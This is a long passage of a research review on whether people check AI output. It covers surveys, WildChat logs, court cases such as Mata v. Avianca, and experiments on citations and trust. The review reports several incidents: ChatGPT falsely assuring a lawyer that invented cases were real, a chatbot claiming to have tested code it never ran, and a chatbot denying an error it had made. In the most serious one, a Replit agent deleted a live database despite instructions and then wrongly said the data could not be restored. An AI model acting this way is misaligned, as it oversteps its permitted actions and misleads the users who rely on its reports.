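"Checking" covered several activities too. Some people searched the web or asked an expert, while others read the text for grammar and tone or confirmed that it answered the prompt. Reading for tone won't reveal a wrong date in an email. Of the 890, 25% mentioned comparing the output with other sources. The real share is probably higher, since people who just wrote "yes" may have left out the details, but the survey doesn't show that three quarters of users compare answers with anything outside the chat.

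Another 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, and many of CNTI's interviewees said the same. Kelley and colleagues worry that people who wait for something suspicious will miss errors that are hard to spot.

### The same theory, opposite habits

Several respondents explained their checking habits by where they thought the answers came from. One didn't check because the AI "has access to the entire internet". Another never checked because they believed AI tools take their responses from data that already exists on the web. In these cases, the belief that chatbots look things up gives people a reason to trust the output, as Mishra fears it might.

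But a third respondent held much the same belief and did check. This person considered AI "notoriously inaccurate" because it gets information from Reddit and other forums where anyone can say anything, and so looked for reputable sources that agreed with it. All three thought the answers came from the web, but they differed in how much they trusted it. A survey that only counts how many people believe the lookup theory would group all three together, although only the third checks. Teaching them that a model generates text might lead the first two to check, but would only give the third another reason to do so.

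Many people gave reasons for checking or not checking that had little to do with how AI works. Some checked because they were responsible for the result, because a mistake could reach a client, or because their employer's AI policy required it. Others didn't check because they only used AI for entertainment, or because checking would take up the time they had hoped to save. One blamed laziness. A more accurate understanding of language models wouldn't do much to change the behavior of someone who knows they should check but doesn't want to.

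### Messages people like

The survey also tested how people react to messages about mistakes. Respondents read hypothetical explanations and short in-product notices, and highlighted words as positive (liked or helpful) or negative (disliked or unhelpful). Kelley and colleagues then compared the number of positive and negative reactions to each phrase.

People preferred instructions to general warnings. One notice contained a reminder that AI can make mistakes, followed by an instruction to verify the results. The instruction got about four positive reactions for every negative one, while the reminder got only 1.5. People especially disliked descriptions of AI giving inconsistent results. Kelley and colleagues conclude that companies should give clear advice on checking instead of repeating vague warnings.

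The advice on checking is sensible, and respondents wanted more of it. One asked how the companies wanted people to double-check. Another asked for quick ways to do it, because having to check seemed to them to defeat the purpose of AI. An office worker can't tell from an instruction to "verify the results" whether to open the cited page, search for the claim or ask a colleague.

The case against warnings is weaker. The exercise recorded liking a phrase and finding it helpful as the same reaction, so it can't identify reminders that people find annoying but useful. Even the unpopular reminder got more positive reactions than negative ones. People were also highlighting words in a survey, with no answer to check, so experiments are needed to show which messages change what users do.

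Respondents also liked reading that AI is constantly improving, and Kelley and colleagues recommend that companies mention it. Companies that sell AI have an incentive to do so, but the message might make users less inclined to check AI output, and the highlighting exercise couldn't detect that effect.

### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

The best-known survey of how people think while using AI at work is *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025). It covered 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week, nearly all of them ChatGPT users. Participants gave 936 usable examples of real tasks they had done with AI. For each example, they said whether they had thought critically and rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to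 evaluate the output.

Participants reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples. After adjusting for the other factors in the statistical model, each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking. For example, if the chance was 60% at one level of confidence, it would be about 43% at one point higher. Each extra point of participants' confidence in their own ability to do the task was associated with about 30% higher odds, and each extra point of confidence in their ability to evaluate the output with about 36% higher odds.

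Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, take this to mean that the effect of confidence depends on what a person is confident about. An AI course that leaves staff feeling "more confident" could therefore go with more scrutiny if they have gained confidence in their own judgement, or less if they have gained it in the tool.

A worker's general trust in generative AI made no measurable difference once the statistical model included their confidence in the AI for the task at hand. For example, no single measure of trust in AI would have predicted how one participant, a lawyer, handled its output in two different tasks. He had noticed that AI tends to invent information that supports whatever point the user is making, so he spent time verifying the laws it found for a case. He didn't think it necessary to correct images from DALL-E, which he used only as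 a visual reference.

However, the result concerns critical thinking in a broad sense, and a participant could truthfully report it without having verified any of the AI's answer. The examples participants read before answering included checking the tone of an email as well as verifying code. In their own descriptions, 114 of the 319 participants mentioned comparing information with outside sources, and 23 mentioned looking into sources the AI had cited. Others talked about improving a prompt or making a text sound less like AI.

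Lee and colleagues also collected reasons for not thinking critically. The most common was trust in or reliance on the AI, which 83 participants mentioned. Some based their trust on a folk theory, such as the assumption that output always accurately reflects the data sources it refers to, which is close to what many of CNTI's interviewees believed about links. Another 55 considered the task trivial, 58 had trouble judging the output, often because they didn't know the subject, and 44 lacked time. A sales representative with a daily quota used AI to save time and had little time to think about the results.

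Workers who don't check a model's output may have colleagues who do. One participant wrote marketing campaigns with ChatGPT and left verification to the colleagues responsible for it. The survey recorded what this participant did, but whether an error reaches customers also depends on those colleagues.

### How most people can both check and not check

The findings in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) seem much more worrying than those of Kelley and colleagues. A University of Melbourne team independently surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, with some of the funding coming from the consulting firm KPMG. Of the employees who used AI, 66% had relied on its output at work without evaluating the information.

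The study asked how often, if ever, people had relied on AI output without evaluating it. The 66% figure combines the 24% who said "rarely" with the 42% who said "sometimes" or more often, so it includes someone who had done it once in a year. It doesn't support the claim in Desmarais's (2025) Euronews report on the study that most employees admit they don't fact-check AI results before using them at work.

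Other answers in the same survey are closer to Kelley's. When Gillespie and colleagues asked employees how often they verified the accuracy of AI output before using it, 56% said most of the time or always. If the same employees answered both questions, at least 22% gave both answers, since 56% and 66% add up to 122%. Both answers can be true of the same person. For example, an analyst who checks 95 answers out of 100 verifies most of the time and has also relied on five answers without evaluating them.

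The headline figures therefore differ largely because they count different things:

| Survey | What the figure counts | Figure | Does it include someone who checks nine answers in ten? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley and colleagues | US adults who check at least sometimes | 75% | Yes |
| Kelley and colleagues | US adults who say they "always" check | 13% | No, if they answer literally |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Employees who verify accuracy most of the time or always | 56% | Yes |
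| Gillespie and colleagues | Employees who have ever relied on output without evaluating it | 66% | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues | Examples in which workers reported critical thinking | 59% | Depends on which examples they choose |

The samples also differ. Kelley and colleagues surveyed Americans who might use AI for a recipe or a client report, while the Melbourne figures cover employees around the world and their use of AI at work. National results vary widely. In New Zealand, 51% had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025, New Zealand summary), compared with 78% in China (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025).

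Chinese employees may report more lapses partly because they use AI more. China has one of the highest rates of AI use at work in the study, and people who use AI more are more likely to have had a lapse at some point, which is what the question asked about. People in different countries may also differ in how willing they are to admit to a lapse. The result therefore doesn't establish that Chinese employees are more careless.

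Employees with some AI training or education were more likely than others to engage critically with AI most of the time or always (53% to 40%). But they were also more likely to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% to 46%), a category that includes relying on unevaluated output and breaking company rules. Heavier use might also help explain this result. The difference remained after Gillespie and colleagues allowed for how often people used AI, but their measure of frequency was fairly coarse. Its top answer, "multiple times a day", covers both someone who asks three questions and someone who asks a hundred.

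Gillespie and colleagues suggest other explanations, including that trained employees may trust AI more or feel entitled to decide for themselves how to use it. The figures don't show whether training makes people careless or whether trained employees leave fewer errors in their work.

Question wording may also matter because some people want to seem responsible. They may exaggerate their checking when asked about it, and play down their lapses when asked about those. Gillespie and colleagues kept their survey anonymous to encourage honesty, but warn that it may still understate complacent use. If so, people probably check less and lapse more than they report. Nobody can work out the size of either error from the surveys alone.

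### What the correlations can't settle

None of these figures shows that false beliefs cause people to check less. Mishra's analysis covers what people believe about chatbots but not whether they check the answers. Kelley and colleagues asked about checking but learned about a participant's beliefs only if the participant volunteered them.

Combining surveys doesn't solve this, because they questioned different people. For example, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens in spring 2026 how much they trusted AI to provide accurate information, and 47% said a great deal or a fair amount. That is close to the 45% who had chosen the database a few months earlier, but the database believers could be equally common among people who trust AI and people who don't.

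The two workplace surveys each asked respondents about both their attitudes and their habits. In the Melbourne study, employees who trusted AI more reported less critical engagement, while those with higher AI literacy, the strongest predictor, reported more. Lee and colleagues also linked confidence in the AI to less critical engagement, but found no separate role for general trust. This may be because they asked about confidence on each task, which could have captured most of what general trust would otherwise have predicted.

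Trust may well reduce checking, but checking can also affect trust. One of Kelley's respondents checked AI results at first and became more trusting after using AI for a long time. Gillespie and colleagues found somewhat more critical engagement among employees who had experienced drawbacks from AI at work, which may mean that bad experiences make people more careful. Surveying people only once can't separate these explanations.

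The task may also influence both answers. One worker in Lee's survey asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound more professional and never thought about checking the result, because the task was easy for ChatGPT. The worker's confidence and lack of checking may both have been reasonable for such a simple task. If many of the examples were like this, the correlation would partly reflect good judgement about where errors are likely.

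People's opinions of themselves can also produce a correlation between reported AI literacy and reported checking, even if the two are unrelated in practice. In the Melbourne study, employees described their own AI knowledge and skill as well as their own critical engagement. Someone with a flattering view of their abilities may overstate both, and someone modest may understate both. The same concern applies to Lee's finding on self-confidence, since a worker who is sure they can evaluate an answer may also be quick to say that they did so.

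More precise survey questions would help with some of this. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) criticises earlier research for relying mainly on general critical thinking tests that predate generative AI, and develops a scale for AI use. Unlike a single yes-or-no question, a scale like this could separate people who verify facts from people who polish their prompts.

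But a survey would also need to find out how often the output was wrong. Kelley and colleagues note that people's inclination to check may change as mistakes become fewer or more subtle. If a worker's tool used to get one answer in ten wrong and now gets one in a thousand wrong, checking less may be sensible. If the errors have only become harder to notice, a worker who checks less is taking a bigger risk than before, but might give the same survey answers.

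## Chat logs, court filings and incident reports

Unlike surveys, which depend on what people say about their habits, chat logs record what people typed, including requests that only make sense if the chatbot has an ability it lacks. One public collection, WildChat, contains about a million conversations that people had between April 2023 and May 2024 with a free chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

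### Requests the chatbot couldn't carry out

*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) reports a search of WildChat for users' mistaken assumptions about what the chatbot could do. The researchers could identify these mistakes because the chatbot's set-up was public. It couldn't open web pages, run programs, make images or remember earlier conversations, so a user who told it to read a website was asking for something it couldn't do.

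The researchers began with 500 random conversations and often disagreed about how to classify them. Someone who asks whether a program "works" may expect the chatbot to run it or only to read it. For the expanded version of the study, released in 2026, they narrowed the list to eight misconceptions that leave clear traces. Language models screened 11,429 English-language conversations containing Python code, and at least one researcher read each remaining candidate. After the researchers removed duplicates and conversations with text in other languages, 754 remained, and 450 of those showed at least one of the eight misconceptions.

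Four of them account for nearly all the cases:

| What users seemed to assume | Example of a request | Conversations | Share in which the chatbot explicitly said it couldn't do something | Share of users who repeated the assumption in another conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can read web pages | Look at a website that explains a programming tool | 221 | 25% | 18% |
| It works like a calculator | Compute an integral | 85 | 26% | 9% |
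| It can run code | Run a program and test if it works | 84 | 36% | 10% |
| It can produce images or sound | Draw a picture of a function | 62 | 63% | 0% |

Only eight conversations showed a belief that the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. In one, the user wanted to finish some code that "you and i were working on earlier" and grew frustrated when the chatbot treated it as new.

These assumptions can lead people to look for an error in the wrong place. One user linked to a weather dataset and asked for a program to analyse it. The chatbot couldn't open the link, so it guessed the column names. When the program crashed, it told the user to check that the dataset had those columns. A user who thought the chatbot had read the file might have looked for a fault in the data. In another conversation, the chatbot claimed to have tested its code on a website, which gave the user a false reason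 to skip testing it.

A chatbot's guesses can also be right. When a user asked about a well-known dataset of Titanic passengers, the chatbot named the real columns, probably because its training text included many programs that used them. Successes like this don't correct the belief that a chatbot reads links.

Users may learn more from failures they can see. The 62 conversations about images and sound came from 62 different internet addresses, which the researchers used as a rough stand-in for users. Nobody seems to have asked twice, perhaps because it's obvious when a picture doesn't appear. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who saw the chatbot fail may have stopped using it, while those who received a convincing fake answer came back. In that case, the difference in the last column would partly reflect who kept using the chatbot.

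### What a log can't reveal about belief

Asking a chatbot for something it can't do doesn't prove that the user believes it can. The user may have been testing the chatbot, or may have pasted in a whole homework assignment without thinking about which parts it could do. The researchers flagged about 18% of the 450 conversations as possible coursework. They therefore describe their cases as potential misconceptions.

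Logs are even less informative about whether users check answers. One user asked for the effective temperature of the Earth, got an answer of about 0.6 kelvin, which is close to absolute zero, and went on to the next problem. The user seems to have missed the error, but may have corrected it on paper. A check that finds an error usually appears in the log only if the user goes back to complain. One user did so after running a script the chatbot had supplied to count a neural network's parameters. The script gave 6,565,536, but the chatbot had said 7,155,072.

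The screening missed some cases, and WildChat probably attracted people who work with computers, so the 450 cases don't measure how common misconceptions are. Many current products can search the web and run code, so some of these requests would now be reasonable.

### Asking a chatbot to account for an error

Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, found 24 WildChat conversations in which a user pursued a chatbot's factual error over several messages and, in six of them, analysed how each message responded to the one before. The users corrected the chatbot, tested it with questions they could already answer, asked it to explain itself or complained.

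One user asked a chatbot for ancient Greek texts about laurels for Olympic athletes. The chatbot quoted a passage and linked to a page, but the user opened the page and couldn't find the line. The user then asked for the full text of that section, which was on the page, and the chatbot produced a longer version of the false quotation. The user sent no more messages. This was a good check because the user compared the answer with the real text.

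Another user noticed that the chatbot had given the wrong catalogue number for an asteroid and asked, "did you hallucinate?" The chatbot denied it and blamed "an error in the information provided". The user replied that AI hallucination was widely known, and then asked where the chatbot had found the incorrect information. This person understood that chatbots make things up and still expected this one to know why it had done so. (Experiments on explanations, covered later, examine why such accounts can be wrong.)

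The chatbot's accounts tended to follow the user's suggestions. When one user asked whether some dead links were fake websites it had made, it said they were and apologised for misleading the user. That user had earlier told it to play an "edgy" character that makes up answers, which probably made that answer more likely. In another conversation, the chatbot said that a link may have changed since it last checked, although it had never checked any link.

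Asking "Are you sure?" can have the same problem. Erdal describes an experiment by Pütz and Esposito in which a chatbot said that 9791 is not a prime number. When asked if it was sure, it apologised and correctly said that 9791 is prime. When asked again, it went back to its first answer. The question prompts another attempt, which may be better, but the user still has to work out which answer to believe.

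Erdal selected these conversations because the user had recognised a mistake, often through prior knowledge, so they can't show how people respond to errors in general. One user, for example, corrected a false account of a Canadian court case about a patient's right to stop treatment, and eventually pasted in 175 words from a reliable source.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

Court records are one of the few places where professionals state under oath what they believed about a chatbot. The best-known example comes from New York, where Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Judge P. Kevin Castel's sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) describes how Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a response and cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

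Schwartz had practised for about 30 years, mainly in state courts, and his firm's research service had only limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family, and testified that he "falsely assumed" it was "like a super search engine". He used it that way, asking it first to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit, then for supporting case law, and then for more cases. He had only excerpts of the decisions when he cited them in a brief filed on 1 March 2023.

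He also tried to check one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, by looking for its full text, but couldn't find it. This should have been a strong warning, but he testified that he thought ChatGPT was finding the case somewhere and that it might be unpublished or difficult to access. According to Fortune (2023), he told the judge that he believed the cases came from "some source I did not have access to". If so, he blamed the failed search on his own limited access because of what he believed about ChatGPT. His testimony doesn't make clear whether he searched before filing the brief or only before sending the court copies of the decisions in April.

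Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. It answered that the cases were real and that he could find them in legal databases such as Westlaw. In *Affidavit*, sworn in May, Schwartz (2023) said that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", which suggested that he had asked before relying on it. In June he said instead that he had asked only after the judge's order of 4 May, which threatened sanctions, and that the answer had confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT was unreliable.

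Asking ChatGPT whether the case was real could not verify it, no matter when he asked. At the time, ChatGPT normally answered without looking anything up. It generated its reply from a conversation that already described *Varghese* as a real decision, so a "yes" was likely whether or not the case existed. The mention of Westlaw was more output from the same model, though it sounded like independent confirmation. He could have checked independently by searching Westlaw himself or asking someone with an account to do it. A current chatbot might search the web in response to the same question, but the user would still have to open the pages it found.

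### How far to believe a plea of ignorance

A lawyer facing sanctions has a reason to say that he didn't know better, because an honest mistake is easier to excuse than knowingly citing fake cases. Judge Castel had to decide whether the lawyers had acted in bad faith.

Judge Castel called it "highly dubious" that Schwartz still couldn't imagine in early May that the cases were invented. By then Schwartz had read the 15 March brief in which Avianca's lawyers said they couldn't find the decisions. He had also failed to find *Varghese* himself, and he had understood from the court's April orders that Castel couldn't find the cases either. Castel concluded that the lawyers had consciously avoided the truth and made false and misleading statements, and sanctioned them and their firm.

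It is easier to accept that Schwartz held the belief at first. He had little to gain from citing cases that the other side was bound to look up, and his requests are better evidence than his later testimony because he wrote them before he was in trouble. The search-engine theory may therefore explain the first brief, but not why he kept defending the cases for weeks afterwards, when withdrawing them would have meant admitting a serious mistake.

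### Search results and edited drafts

Lawyers in more recent cases have given other explanations. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, November 2026) quoted a Guardian report about a senior prosecutor in England who had cited a case that didn't exist. The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. Schwartz mistook a chatbot for a search engine, but this prosecutor apparently used an actual search engine that showed an AI answer with its results. Someone who does this may not realise they are relying on AI. Whether that was true of the prosecutor is uncertain, and two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

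Even a tool that does search case law needs checking. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found legal research systems with retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, admitted using a generative AI tool to revise a brief without verifying its citations, after the other side complained of invented quotations. The lawyer hadn't used AI for research. A model that revises a text generates a new version of it, and can change a quotation along with the sentence around it, though a person might reasonably expect a request for better wording to leave the substance alone. O'Brien and colleagues noticed similar trust among programmers who asked for one change to a long program and expected the rest to come back intact.

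The Delaware lawyer then filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The other side had already found the error, but the lawyer still failed to correct it. A false belief about AI could explain how the quotations got into the brief, but it hardly explains why the descriptions stayed in after someone had pointed them out.

### What the case counts leave out

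Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions involving AI-generated falsehoods, mostly fake citations. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill (2026). Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. The total therefore overstates the number of lawyers caught relying on such material in their work.

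The database also leaves out many errors. Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it doesn't cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court filings. If a lawyer finds an invented case before filing a brief, or the opponent fails to notice it, no court decision mentions it. Invented cases are also easier to expose than real cases that a brief describes slightly wrongly, so they probably make up a larger share of the database than of all AI errors in legal work.

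Counts for one country vary widely with the method. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reviewed published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. A month earlier, the barrister Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had reached 100 cases, but it covers the whole United Kingdom and includes suspected cases.

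None of these figures gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. The number must be large, since in a 2026 survey cited by Hicks, 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms over the summer) said they used AI at work. Two thousand known failures are consistent with careful checking by most lawyers, but also with careless checking that nobody noticed. The records are therefore more useful for studying how checks fail than how often they fail.

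### When reviewers don't open the references

Schwartz wasn't allowed to practise in the federal court that heard Mata's case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but didn't look up any of the cases. He trusted Schwartz, having worked with him for more than 25 years. There is no sign that LoDuca asked how Schwartz had done the research, so his own beliefs about ChatGPT hardly mattered.

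Something similar can happen in a much larger organisation. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare, and published the report in July 2025. In October, the Associated Press reported that Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, had found up to 20 errors in the report, including references to research that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Rudge first noticed a book attributed to a law professor at his own university. He had never heard of the book, and its title seemed to be outside her field.

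Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were incorrect and agreed to refund part of its fee. The corrected report disclosed that the firm had used a generative AI tool based on OpenAI's models. The department said the substance and recommendations hadn't changed. That may be true, but readers can't be as confident in a recommendation after learning that some of the cited support never existed.

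Deloitte didn't publicly blame AI for the errors or explain what its staff had believed about the tool, so the case is weak evidence about folk theories. It is better evidence about review. An invented book is easy to detect if someone searches for it, and neither the firm nor the department caught the errors before publication. The person who did was an outsider who knew the field, which is the kind of surprise that also alerted CNTI's interviewees to errors. Each reviewer may have assumed that someone else had checked the references, though nobody has established this. (A later section covers workplace rules for review.)

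Erdal mentions another such report, which the Norwegian municipality of Tromsø commissioned to support closing eight schools. It cited eleven sources that didn't exist, and its authors later admitted relying on ChatGPT.

### Asking an agent whether it can undo the damage

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit when the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin described the incident in posts on X as it unfolded, and said he had told the agent to make no more changes without permission.

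Lemkin then asked whether he could get the data back. The agent told him that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, couldn't restore the database and that all previous versions were gone. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

It was natural to ask the agent, since it had deleted the data and was part of Replit's product. People may assume that a company's agent knows how the company's product works, just as the scientist in an earlier interview study assumed that an employer's chatbot could look up company information. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the agent hadn't had access to the proper internal documentation. He confirmed that it had deleted the data, called this unacceptable and said that users could restore an entire project with one click.

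Schwartz asked ChatGPT about its own output and got false reassurance, while Lemkin got a false alarm. The false alarm could have done as much harm if Lemkin had believed it and started to rebuild the database by hand. His account is more convincing than a plea of ignorance in court because he posted it at the time and the company confirmed the main facts. He also had a large audience, so a similar incident involving a less prominent user might never have become known.

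## Experiments on references and source links

Many of CNTI's interviewees trusted an answer because it came with links, but few opened any. They seemed to believe that a reference shows that the chatbot took its answer from the source and that something had checked the answer against it. Experiments can show how this belief affects people, because researchers can add, remove or spoil the links without changing the answer. The harm the belief does also depends on how often references are faulty.

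### Three ways a reference can fail

Suppose the chatbot tells the office manager from the earlier example that the notice period is four weeks, and links to a source. The source may not exist, it may not mention notice periods, or it may give the same figure and be wrong, like a blog post from before the law changed. The manager can catch most invented sources by opening the link. If the page is real, she has to read it to find out whether it supports the claim, and compare it with something more authoritative to find out whether it is right.

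Models often invent sources when they can't search, as ChatGPT did with the court cases in *Mata v. Avianca*. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. Depending on the model, 10% to 98% of the responses contained an invented reference. For the five models released in 2026, the share was 35%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest share, 10%. It declined about half the requests and invented 21% of the references when it did answer.

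The task was somewhat artificial because 50 of the 69 missing references had been invented in published papers, so there was no original to recover. But *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) also found high rates in academic writing, where 11% to 57% of references from ten models failed verification. Even when the models in the biomedical test named a real paper with a working identifier, they listed its authors correctly only about half the time. In the incorrect lists, the first author was usually right and the others were invented.

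Web search makes invented sources less common. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten models and research agents, most of them from 2025 or earlier. Between 5% and 18% of the links didn't open. Between 3% and 13% had no saved copy in the Internet Archive either, so those pages probably never existed.

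A long list of links didn't mean the links were reliable. In a second test, GPT-5.1 gave about 46 links per question and 8.5% of them didn't open, compared with 11 links and 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Software can fix most of this problem. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing their own links, fewer than 1% of the links in the final answers were confirmed dead.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

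Links to real pages that don't support the claim are now more common than invented links, and harder for software to detect. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models with web search 11,200 questions from expert forums and compared 761,495 citations with the cited pages. In 31% of cases, the page didn't support the sentence or the sentence distorted the page. The rate ranged from 12% to 45% across models. Most citations either fully supported the sentence or didn't support it at all, so a user who reads the page has a good chance of spotting the problem.

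For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) collected the AI Overviews that Google showed above its search results for about 3,500 health questions in September 2026. They estimate that the cited pages supported 57% of the statements with citations. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited gave that instruction.

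Other audits found fewer failures. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which tested models on biomedical research questions, nearly all the cited papers existed, but 11% or 16% of them failed to support the claim, depending on which AI model judged them. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of this research, reports an audit by Xu and colleagues that found insufficient support for about 11% of 98,020 claims. The studies covered different products and subjects, set different standards for support, and used AI models for most of the judging, so the range of roughly 10% to 45% is more informative than any single figure.

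Even when a citation supports a claim, the claim may not have come from the cited source. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that van Dort and Heuss traced what happens inside a model with retrieval and found that whether it attached a citation to a statement was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. A model can write a sentence from what it learned in training and then cite a page on the same subject.

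A model's answers can become more accurate while its references get worse. The AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews and found them accurate about nine times in ten. The Decoder reports that accuracy improved when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but that the share of correct answers whose links didn't fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. Users of the newer version would therefore find it harder to confirm a correct answer from its links.

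### Sources that are wrong themselves

None of these audits directly measured how often a cited page supports a claim but is itself wrong. The closest figure comes from Seo and colleagues, who found that 27% of citations led to a type of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. A blog can be right, so the share of wrong sources may be much lower.

Models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other. Only 8% of GPT-5's citations were to unsuitable sources, but 42% of its citations misrepresented the page. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30% and 12%. A user who has learned to trust one chatbot's links may therefore need to check for a different fault when they switch to another.

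Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians. They found no relationship between an overview's accuracy and how well its citations supported it. Errors in the automated grading could have hidden a weak relationship, but the result suggests that checking an answer against its sources is a poor way to tell whether the medical advice is right. The sources may also be AI-generated. The same survey of audits cites a study in which a detector labelled about 16% of 19,154 cited pages that way, although such detectors make mistakes.

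### Links raise trust slightly, even when they are bad

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports the largest experiment on how people respond to links. In March and April 2024, each of the 4,927 US adults in the study read answers to nine searches on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. The text came from Google's AI Overviews and was the same for everyone. The researchers randomly assigned people to see it with links, without links, or with one of several other features. Participants rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

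Links raised trust by 0.09 points, equivalent to one person in eleven raising their score by a full point while everyone else's stayed the same. Willingness to share the answer with a friend rose by 0.12 points on the same scale. People without a college degree responded more strongly to links. Frequent users of generative AI responded about as much as everyone else.

In some of the answers, the researchers had replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust in these answers was 0.02 points lower, which could easily be chance. But a participant who opened a different link would have found nothing wrong, so the experiment is better evidence that people don't notice bad links than that they don't care about them.

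Google's own answer to a search about government policy to fight inflation had a more serious fault. It included measures for fighting deflation, such as higher government spending, and cited an article about deflation. This was nevertheless one of only three searches for which links clearly raised trust, even though anyone who opened the article should have seen the problem from its title.

Links raised trust by 0.09 points, but people who saw them spent about six seconds longer on each page and clicked slightly more. The click count included clicks on the rating questions, so it doesn't show how many people opened a link. Across the AI conditions, each extra point of trust was associated with only about one second less on a page, so the small rise in trust is weak evidence that links make people careless.

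### Highlighting, explanations and other people's ratings

Li and Aral tested other features on separate groups and compared each with the plain AI answer. In one group, green highlighting marked statements for which Google found similar content on the web, and orange marked statements for which it found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points. Trust was 0.34 points lower for answers with only orange than for answers with both colours, so most of the drop probably came from the orange-only answers.

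The researchers conclude that showing the AI's confidence lowers trust whether the confidence is high or low. But nobody saw answers with only green highlighting, so the experiment can't show how people respond to high confidence alone. People who saw highlighting spent about five seconds less on each page. The highlighting made them more sceptical, but there is no sign that they used the colours to decide which statements to examine.

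Another group first read a short text about how Google's system works, adapted from Google's own description. The text had no measurable effect on average trust, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. It said that support from "high-quality web results" reduced hallucination, and listed limitations such as misrepresented facts. A text like this could strengthen the belief that an AI answer with sources has been verified. Because the text was brief and partly promotional, it is a weak test of teaching people how language models work.

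Another group saw what percentage of users had supposedly found the answer helpful. The researchers picked the number at random, either from 65% to 95% or from 5% to 35%. Low ratings reduced trust scores by 0.21 points compared with high ones, more than twice the effect of links, although the ratings gave no information about accuracy.

Finally, some people saw the same text presented as an ordinary search result instead of as AI output. They were 0.14 points more willing to share it. Their trust was 0.04 points higher, but that difference was not significant in a second statistical test.

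### Random citations and the people who looked at them

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 participants each asked a website ten questions of their own in March 2024. The website answered with GPT-4, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned them to see zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations relevant to the answer, while others saw citations from earlier participants' questions.

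Average trust was 7.7 with no citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. The difference between one and five citations could be due to chance. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by about 0.4 points compared with none.

Ding and colleagues report that trust rose even when the citations were random, but by their figures the increase was only about 0.13 points, which is small enough to be chance. They also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the results look more precise than they are. The experiment gives good evidence that citations raise trust and that random ones have less effect, but only weak evidence that random citations raise trust compared with no citations.

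This seems to conflict with Li and Aral's finding that bad links made no difference. But when participants in Ding's experiment got random citations, all of them were irrelevant, and hovering over a number showed the web address, so the problem was harder to miss than a single bad link among several good ones.

GPT-4 had not used even the relevant citations to write its answer, although the links looked like its sources. It wrote the answer first, and the website then searched Google for related pages.

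Participants hovered over a citation in only about 10% of the answers that had any, and 42% of the participants who could do so did it at least once. Hovering counted as checking in the study, even if the participant didn't open the cited page.

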